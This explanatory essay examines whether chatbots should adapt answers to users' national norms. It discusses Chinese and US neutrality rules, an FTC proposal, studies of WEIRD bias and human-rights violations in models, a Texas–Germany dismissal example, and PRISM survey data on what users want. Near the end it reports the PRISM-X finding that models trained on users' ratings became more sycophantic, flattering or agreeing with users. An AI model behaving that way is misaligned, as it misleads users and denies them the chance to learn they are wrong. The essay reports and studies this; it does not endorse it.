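These rules apply to services for the public in mainland China, and they don't require Chinese companies to apply the same restrictions to versions for customers abroad. But making a second version costs money, and researchers have found the restrictions in models that anyone can download, even when the questions are in English.

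### American rules on neutrality

The United States has begun to regulate the neutrality of chatbots, starting with those the government buys, but it has no list of values that they must uphold. The July 2025 executive order that Humphreys criticised requires language models in federal agencies to be truthful and to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The White House budget office issued instructions in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to add them to their purchasing procedures, so this order is in effect. Companies can largely comply by handing over documents such as system instructions and evaluations.

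The second measure would reach products for the public. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer law, asked for comments on its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which addresses AI companies that distort answers for undisclosed ideological ends. The FTC relies on an old ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. Under its theory, a company may have deceived people if they reasonably expect an accurate answer and it has secretly steered the model towards some other goal. The FTC names Colorado's AI law as one that seems to push companies into this, and says that complying with such a law would be no excuse.

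A company could avoid the problem by telling users what its model is meant to do. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit says the disclosure would have to be more visible the further the model departs from what users expect. The firm also notes that a policy statement creates no new legal duties. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) likewise describes the proposed statement as explaining how the commission would use its existing power.

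Tori Noble and Hayley Tsukayama of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, want the commission to withdraw the proposal. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* (2026), they object that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth". The proposal is about disclosure, but it raises the same problem as the executive order because officials would decide which answers count as distorted. Comments closed on 31 July, and the statement still appears to be a proposal.

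### American neutrality abroad

Both measures could affect users in other countries, though neither is aimed at them. A company could keep a separate model for federal agencies, as it could for Abu Dhabi. But if it trains one model for everyone, it has a reason to make that model neutral by the standard of its largest government customer. OpenAI's own evaluation of political bias, described in October 2025, also started with questions in American English.

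A position that counts as neutral in Washington can be partisan elsewhere. India's constitution lets the state reserve university places and government jobs for disadvantaged castes. Indians argue about which groups should qualify and for how long, but all the large parties accept some reservation. A model trained to treat such measures as a contested ideology would give an Indian student a distorted picture of her own country's politics. The order wouldn't require this, since it allows accurate descriptions of Indian law and concerns only judgments that developers build in on purpose. But training can affect more than its intended target, and a model that has learned to be cautious about diversity programmes in the United States may well treat caste reservations in India the same way.

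There is little sign so far that the order has led American models to a common political position, even in the United States. More than a year after the order, Grok and GPT still recommended opposite parties in Convovo's midterm test. Those were not the versions that federal agencies buy, and the test can't show how either model would have answered without the order. A better test would compare successive versions of one model on questions from several countries and look for changes on the subjects the order singles out.

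The FTC's proposal might have a more direct effect on country versions. American consumer law can cover a company's dealings with foreigners when important parts of the conduct take place in the United States, and OpenAI trains its models there. If the commission adopted its theory and applied it to foreign laws as it does to Colorado's, a version of ChatGPT with a royalist line could count as deceptive, though telling users about the line might avoid this. This is speculative, because the commission wrote the statement with American states in mind and may have no interest in protecting Emirati readers. But such a policy would give OpenAI a legal reason to keep its promise about notices, which now rests on the company's word.

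## Whether a chatbot should follow the norms of the user's country

Companies and governments are already adapting chatbots to particular countries, but that doesn't settle whether a chatbot should follow local norms. The argument that it should has four premises:

1. Every answer to a contested question frames it in some way.
2. The framing influences people.
3. A few foreign companies now choose the framing for many societies.
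4. Those societies have a claim to choose it themselves.

All four are partly true, but they support telling users where an answer's assumptions come from at least as well as they support replacing those assumptions with local ones.

### Framing, influence and choice

A chatbot can avoid assuming a country by asking where the user lives or comparing several systems, as models in Wang and Suresh's test often did when they were free to. This works well for facts but less well for values, because even a comparison has to emphasise something, as De Bie argues. An answer therefore needs some framing, though not necessarily a national one.

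Influence isn't always harmful. If a Dane reads an American economist and changes her mind about the minimum wage, she may have learned something. But she knows the economist is American, whereas a chatbot's answer may not show which country's norms it reflects. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues write in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) that models often give confident but inconsistent advice, and that this affects users' own judgements. Users who form an opinion this way have not learned much, because the model could have given them a different answer on another day.

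Nobody has to use a foreign chatbot, but people who do haven't necessarily chosen its framing. They can't choose between framings they don't notice, and no company advertises how its model discusses unions. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) compares AI companies to social media platforms, which presented themselves as neutral until they had become hard to avoid. It calls the companies' power to define appropriate behaviour for a global audience "private, unaccountable sovereignty". Americans also have little say in these decisions, but they can vote for the government that regulates the companies.

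The claim that a society should choose its own norms is strongest for law. Danish labour law applies even to Danes who dislike it, because a parliament they helped elect passed it, but they are still free to think it unfair. A chatbot that presented the values behind the law as the Danish view would go further than parliament did.

### Who decides what a country thinks

People in the same country disagree, so "the national view" usually means the majority's view or the government's. Even in Norway, only 36% of the participants in the experiment by Almås and colleagues held the egalitarian view. A chatbot that assumed everyone in Norway held that view would be wrong about most of them. In a country without free elections, the government may decide what the national view is, and a chatbot that follows it will side with the government against its critics.

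A country label can also lead models to stereotype users. For example, models gave people from Japan more collectivist advice than Japanese survey answers on authority would suggest. Sorensen and colleagues warn that adapting a model to a broadly defined group can "flatten" the people in it. The risk is smaller if the model uses the label only for facts. A chatbot can infer from "I live in Japan" which labour law applies, but not whether the user wants to put her parents' wishes before her own.

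A foreign default often misrepresents even more people than a local majority view would, which is a good reason not to keep it. But a chatbot can also explain what people in the country disagree about, without taking the majority's side.

### Local norms and human rights

Some local norms deny people their rights. Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (*Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, 2025) examined whether less WEIRD models are more likely to give answers that conflict with human rights. They put questions from the World Values Survey to five models, including BLOOM, an open model trained on text in 46 languages.

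For each model, they ranked countries by how closely people's answers matched the model's. They also ranked the countries by how Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic they are. Kendall's tau measures how similar two such rankings are. Without ties, it is:

τ = (pairs of countries in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Identical rankings give 1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. A high value for "democratic" means the model's answers tend to be closer to those of people in more democratic countries.

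GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM then judged whether each answer violated the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights or one of three regional charters. An answer counted as a violation if at least two of the three models classified it as one.

| Model | τ, Western | τ, democratic | Violations, UN declaration | Southeast Asian charter | Arab charter | African charter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 13.9% | 16.7% | 13.0% | 15.3% |
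| GPT-4 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 11.9% | 13.5% | 10.8% | 13.1% |
| Llama-3 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 14.7% | 15.8% | 16.4% | 16.2% |
| Qwen | 0.14 | 0.30 | 14.0% | 13.7% | 15.4% | 15.6% |
| BLOOM | 0.11 | 0.30 | 15.6% | 14.2% | 12.3% | 15.2% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the less WEIRD models, BLOOM and Qwen, were 2% to 4% more likely to violate human rights. This is consistent with a comparison with GPT-4 under the UN declaration, where their violation rates were 3.7 and 2.1 percentage points higher. But GPT-3.5, which they call the most WEIRD model, did almost as badly as Qwen, and it had more violations than BLOOM under all three regional charters. Averaged over the four documents, BLOOM had fewer violations than any model except GPT-4.

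The examples don't show a clear trade-off either. BLOOM and Llama-3 agreed that a man who cannot father children is not a real man. But GPT-3.5 agreed that a man should always know where his wife or girlfriend is, that men should be the ones to provide for the family, and that avoiding pregnancy is a woman's responsibility.

Some of the "violations" are factual claims about governments violating rights, rather than value judgements that approve of it. For example, GPT-4 and BLOOM answered that opposition candidates are prevented from running "fairly often" in "this country's elections". The prompt didn't name a country, and in many countries that answer would be correct.

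The judges' accuracy is also less impressive than it looks. Two of the researchers checked 150 answers by hand, with an expert settling disagreements, and found that the model judges had judged 91% of them correctly. But if about 14% of these answers were violations, as in the full results, a judge that never found a violation would have been right about 86% of the time.

The study can't establish that making a model less WEIRD makes it more likely to violate human rights, because the five models differ in size, age and training as well as in their values, and nobody adapted any of them to a country. A better test would adapt one model to several countries and compare its answers before and after, leaving out questions about facts.

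The human survey answers are much better evidence that local opinion can conflict with rights. In New Zealand, 91% of respondents said a man is never justified in beating his wife, compared with 23% in Tajikistan. A chatbot that followed majority opinion in Tajikistan would tell a woman whose husband beats her that he may have had good reason. Tajikistan has had a law on preventing domestic violence since 2013, so that answer would also conflict with the country's official norms.

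It would be reasonable to let chatbots adapt within limits set by human rights, as OpenAI says it does with its red lines. Critics may object that these limits are Western too, but the regional charters weaken that objection, since governments in Southeast Asia, the Arab world and Africa adopted them, and Zhou and colleagues describe them all as committed to dignity and equality. Still, governments don't always represent their people, and lists of rights differ. For example, the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives workers a right to protection against unjustified dismissal. Few Americans would call that a human right, so a chatbot that used the European list everywhere would be applying European labour norms in Texas.

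### A dismissal in Texas and in Germany

Suppose one person in Texas and another in Germany ask a chatbot, "Is it fair to dismiss someone without giving a reason?" A good answer has to separate the law, the evidence on the effects of dismissal rules, and the values involved.

Employment law differs a great deal between countries. According to *Wrongful Discharge*, a guide from the Texas Workforce Commission, an employer or employee can normally end the job "for any reason, or even for no particular reason at all". There are many exceptions. For example, an employer may not dismiss someone because of race, religion or sex, or for doing jury duty, taking part in union activity or refusing to commit a crime. An employment contract or union agreement can also limit the employer's freedom to dismiss people.

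In Germany, employers need a reason to dismiss most workers who have been in their job for more than six months. Under the dismissal protection act, reproduced in Arbeitsagentur's *Kündigungsschutzgesetz (KSchG)*, the reason must relate to the worker's conduct, the worker personally (such as a long illness) or urgent business needs, and the employer must prove the facts behind it in court. The act generally applies only in businesses with more than ten full-time staff, according to Justizportal Niedersachsen's *Merkblatt Kündigung/Kündigungsschutz*, a leaflet from the labour courts of one German state.

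But according to the same leaflet, the dismissal letter usually doesn't have to state a reason, although the chamber of commerce IHK says the worker is entitled to be told one. A chatbot that tells a German "your dismissal is invalid because the letter gives no reason" would usually be wrong, even though German employers do need a reason. The worker has only three weeks to go to court before the dismissal normally counts as valid, so she may need to know about that deadline more urgently than she needs an opinion on fairness.

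German dismissal law may also change soon. The government plans to loosen protection for top earners, according to business-on.de's *Kündigungsschutzreform* (2026). Employers' associations want the same for people with middle or even lower incomes, *Arbeitgeber fordern Lockerung des Kündigungsschutzes* (2026) reports. If a model was trained before November 2026, its answers won't reflect either proposal unless it searches the web. The proposals also show that Germans don't all share the values behind their present law.

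Evidence on the effects of dismissal protection can help with part of the question. Employers often argue that they would hire more people if dismissals were easier. Ullmann and Bothfeld (2008) concluded that companies' common assumptions about the effects of the German act were unfounded, but the study is old and came from an institute close to the unions. US research mostly concerns adding a few exceptions to a system with little protection, so it may not predict what would happen if Germany loosened its much stricter rules. A chatbot should tell both users which country its evidence comes from.

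Even perfect evidence wouldn't settle whether it is fair to dismiss a worker without giving a reason. Some people think an employer should be able to do so because a worker can leave without explaining herself. Others think the company owes her a good reason because losing a job usually hurts a worker much more than losing one worker hurts a company. Some would accept dismissal without a reason in a five-person bakery but not in a large company. All these views have supporters in both places.

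### Three ways to serve many views

Sorensen and colleagues describe three ways for a model to reflect the fact that people disagree. It can present all the reasonable views (Overton pluralism), adapt to a particular view (steerable pluralism), or give each answer as often as a given population would (distributional pluralism). Applied to the question about dismissal, they would produce these answers:

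| Approach | User in Texas | User in Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Present the reasonable views | Explains the cases for mutual freedom, for a duty to justify dismissal, and for different rules in small firms | Explains the same three cases |
| Adapt to a chosen view | Answers as, say, a Texan business owner or a Texan trade unionist would | Answers as a German business owner or trade unionist would |
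| Match a population | Answers "fair" as often as Texans do | Answers "fair" as often as Germans do |

Overton pluralism takes its name from the Overton window, the range of ideas the public considers acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. They put answers that can be conclusively verified in a separate category. The German three-week deadline is one of these, so a chatbot should simply state it.

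It is hard to decide which views are reasonable and whose opinions should determine the range of views a chatbot presents. A range based only on German opinion might leave out the case for letting every employer dismiss people freely, which one based only on Texan opinion would include. If the range covers both places, users in both see the whole debate. Setting it too wide creates false balance by giving fringe views the same space as common ones. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each view has, which would also let the chatbot tell a German user what other Germans think without adopting their opinion. Presenting several views looks technically feasible, since *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a single small model to do so.

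According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), steerable pluralism includes cultural prompting and most attempts to align a model with a particular culture. It's useful when the user chooses the view. A German union representative preparing for a negotiation may want the strongest case for dismissal protection, and then the employer's best reply. If the chatbot chooses a German view for her, it has to guess what Germans think, and stereotypes become a problem again.

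Distributional pluralism has an exact definition. For a question *x* and every possible answer *y*, the model should satisfy:

P(model answers *y* to *x*) = P(a random member of the population answers *y* to *x*)

Suppose that 60% of Texans and 20% of Germans considered dismissal without a reason fair (these figures are invented). A chatbot that gave each answer as often as people where the user lives hold that view would tell about six in ten Texans, but only two in ten Germans, that such dismissal is fair. That could help a researcher test survey questions on a simulated population, but it's a poor way to advise anyone, because each user gets something like the opinion of a randomly chosen neighbour. It would also repeat harmful views, telling most people who asked in Tajikistan that wife-beating can be justified.

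Sorensen and colleagues also report early evidence that standard post-training makes models worse at matching a population's spread of views. That matters to pollsters, but a chatbot can still explain the spread in a single answer.

For the dismissal question, the best default is for the chatbot to state the law of the user's country, say where its evidence comes from, and give the main American and European views on fairness. It can argue for one view if the user asks. This approach follows local norms where they are legally binding and lets the user decide whether they are right.

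### What users ask for

Few studies have asked people whether they want a chatbot to share their country's values. The best evidence comes from PRISM, a dataset collected in late 2023 from 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Before talking to several models, they wrote in their own words how an AI should behave and what it shouldn't do. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale sorted the answers by the values that people mentioned:

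| Request | Share of people |
|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 49% |
| Friendliness and care | 23% |
| Usefulness | 22% |
| Politeness | 22% |
| Safety | 21% |
| Adapting to the person or situation | 12% |
| Fairness and equality | 12% |
| Diverse views or sources | 10% |

Truthfulness was the only value that more than a quarter of people requested, and those who did meant different things by it. Some wanted only facts, others wanted experts' sources or all sides of an issue, and some wanted to hear things that are unpopular or "politically incorrect". An answer about dismissal that cites the German statute would satisfy someone who wants a reliable source, but not someone who wants to hear why the statute might be wrong.

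Another 18% did not want an AI to influence people or to be biased. Some objected to Western bias, some to "woke" bias and some to a white, male, European viewpoint. One person asked for impartiality because of "the strong influence that powerful countries with big economies have". Presenting several views fits these requests better than adopting the local majority's view, although hardly anyone was thinking specifically about national norms.

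Some requests varied by region. People from Germanic Europe were 21 percentage points more likely than others to ask for prudence, such as admitting uncertainty, and people from the Nordic region were 19 points more likely to ask for an AI that adapts to the person or situation. Latin Americans were 13 points less likely to ask for truthfulness. The largest differences by education and gender were about 12 points. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale treat these results as exploratory. All the participants were English-speaking online workers, 600 of the 1,500 came from samples designed to represent Britain and the United States, and only one African country was included. Their short answers also leave out anything that didn't come to mind, and somebody who has always received answers about the right country may not think to ask for them.

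In a more direct question, PRISM participants rated how important it was that an AI "reflects my values or cultural perspectives", on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 54.2, the lowest of the seven qualities that *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compares. Factuality averaged 88.7 and helpfulness 89.6. Ratings also varied more for shared values than for any other quality, so some participants evidently care about them a great deal.

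Their reasons for preferring one answer to others were somewhat different. Shared values scored 67.0 on a similar scale, ahead of creativity and diversity of views. That score excludes people who marked the question as not applicable, so it may overstate how much values mattered overall. Still, people may care more about a model's values when reading an answer about politics or family than when thinking about AI in general.

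A company could try to fit a chatbot to each user's values instead of the norms of her country. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by inviting back 530 of the original participants two years later to compare four versions of Llama without knowing which was which. People preferred a version trained on their own earlier ratings to the ordinary model, but only slightly preferred it to one trained on everyone's ratings. Both trained versions were also more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to flatter users or agree with them. If a model learns to agree with a user's politics, she has fewer chances to find out that she is wrong.

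Participants also favoured systems that ask for their preferences over systems that infer them from demographics or past chats. A chatbot can do this with the question about dismissal by asking "Where do you work?" before it answers. It would then know whether the three-week deadline applies, without having to guess what the user thinks is fair.
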